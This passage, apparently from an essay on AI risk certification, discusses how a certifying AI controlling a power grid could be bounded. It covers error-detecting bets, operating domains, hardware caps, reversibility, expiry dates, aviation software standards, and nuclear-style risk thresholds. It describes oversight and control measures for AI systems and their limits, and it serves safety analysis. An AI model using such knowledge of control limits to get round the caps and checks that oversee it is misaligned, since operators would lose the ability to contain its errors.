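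Betting on single failures during extreme heat works better. If the rival model gives each transformer a 10% chance of failing on a very hot day, one failure multiplies the stake by about 90, while a very hot day without failures reduces it by 19%. The first single failure therefore raises the alarm unless more than seven very hot days have passed without one. Under that model, a very hot day has an 18% chance of exactly one failure and a 1% chance of two, so a single failure is much more likely to come first.

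This test works only because somebody suspected heat and because single failures are survivable. It can't detect errors in situations the grid hasn't yet been in. For example, months of data with the gas plant running will give no sign of a faulty relay that trips only when the plant switches off. A planner may also choose actions that lead to such situations. A low stake is weak evidence that the model is right, because it may mean only that nobody placed the right bet.

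### Limits that need less modelling

A certificate can exclude some unfamiliar situations by covering only conditions for which engineers have good records. Makers of self-driving systems define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The certifying AI for the grid could refuse to approve anything when the temperature is above 35 °C and hand control to a simpler backup. That would prevent some modelling errors from causing harm, but the AI would be unavailable on the days operators might need it most.

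Physical caps reduce the damage from errors that remain. The RobotCorp case includes hard limits on the robots' output that no code can override. On the grid, hardware could limit the AI to controlling 50 megawatts of demand. Suppose the worst error under this cap costs £1 million. A 1 in 100 chance of that error has an expected cost of £10,000, the same as a one in a million chance of a £10 billion blackout. About 300 trials without a failure can support a bound of 1 in 100, but no feasible number of trials of a national grid can support a bound of one in a million. Engineers must still show that losing 50 megawatts won't set off a wider failure. Caps are harder to impose on harms that spread as information, because people can copy a stolen file or malicious program without limit.

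If operators can reverse an action quickly, they need to know less about its consequences. Suppose a mistake takes at least 20 minutes to push voltage out of its safe band, and the gas plant restarts in 10. The operators then depend mainly on those two times being right and the alarm working. But an action that is reversible in normal conditions may not be reversible in a crisis. Some power plants, for example, need electricity from the grid to restart.

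A specification can also limit how much risk an action adds compared with doing nothing, an example Ammann gives in her 2026 thesis. Doubts that affect both choices equally then cancel out, but the total risk added by many actions also needs a limit.

AI developers face a similar problem with "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers choose different baselines, including human performance. If they always used the previous model as the baseline, small increases could add up to a large one that no single comparison would reveal.

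An expiry date limits the time in which an assumption can fail unnoticed. If the chance of this is 1% a year, it is about 0.25% over three months and nearly 10% over ten years. RobotCorp's claim covers three months. Any change to the AI model, the software around it or its permissions also suspends the agent's right to add code directly until the company repeats its checks. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a system, when other industries maintain a safety case from early development until the system is retired.

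### How aviation treats what it cannot measure

Aviation combines a numerical target with required work. Each type of failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate failure rates for many physical parts from records, but they can't run software long enough to demonstrate a rate that low.

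DO-178C, the standard for civil aircraft software, grades software from A to E by how dangerous its failure would be and requires more checking at the more dangerous levels. Bloomfield and Rushby count 71 objectives for the most critical software, one of which is that engineers can verify each low-level requirement. The numerical limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure, while the required checking covers software that could contribute to such a failure but whose own failure rate nobody can measure.

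This is a promising pattern for a certifying AI, because engineers can check whether someone has done the work even if they can't check the probability. But frontier AI has no comparable standard, as Barrett and colleagues pointed out in 2025. Airlines also accumulate millions of flight hours every year, which lets regulators find out whether the required work is enough. A standard for preventing an unprecedented AI catastrophe would have no such record.

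### Thresholds for AI catastrophe

AI developers have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons. The phrase identifies a real danger but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance as a quantified probability and severity. The framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for such harm.

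*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common limits on the expected harm from misuse, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Analysts would model representative scenarios and separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen without it. This would make companies directly comparable, but only on the modeled scenarios.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic AI risk is that analysts can't list the possible catastrophes. It recommends that some people write detailed scenarios while others independently estimate their likelihood and cost, as insurers do. That should produce a longer list, but it wouldn't prove that the list is complete.

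British nuclear safety offers a more precise model. It treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. RobotCorp's allowance of 1 in 10,000 every three months is about 1 in 2,500 a year, which is above the nuclear industry's upper limit, although the two figures cover somewhat different harms.

A conditional certificate might meet the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for some AI risks. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is unsound. To keep the total probability of harm below the limit, harm must occur in fewer than 1 in 10 of the cases where the argument is unsound. Physical caps and a tested backup could make that plausible. To keep the total below one in a million, harm must occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases, and there is little evidence for such a claim when the catastrophe is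 unprecedented.

If the limit is set on expected harm, the allowed probability of a catastrophe falls as the harm it would do rises. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths is one expected death. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, one expected death corresponds to a probability of 1 in a billion. None of these forms of certificate could support a probability that low unless a physical limit ruled the catastrophe out.

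British regulation also requires operators to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle for existential risks, whose severity seems infinite even when their probability is tiny. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so the principle can't determine when to stop reducing the risk until someone gives the loss a finite value or sets a maximum probability. Ammann wants the people affected to help choose acceptable levels of risk. If they chose two limits, as in the nuclear industry, the certifying AI could approve actions whose risk is below the lower limit, reject those above the upper limit and refer the rest to people who can gather more evidence or add a cap.
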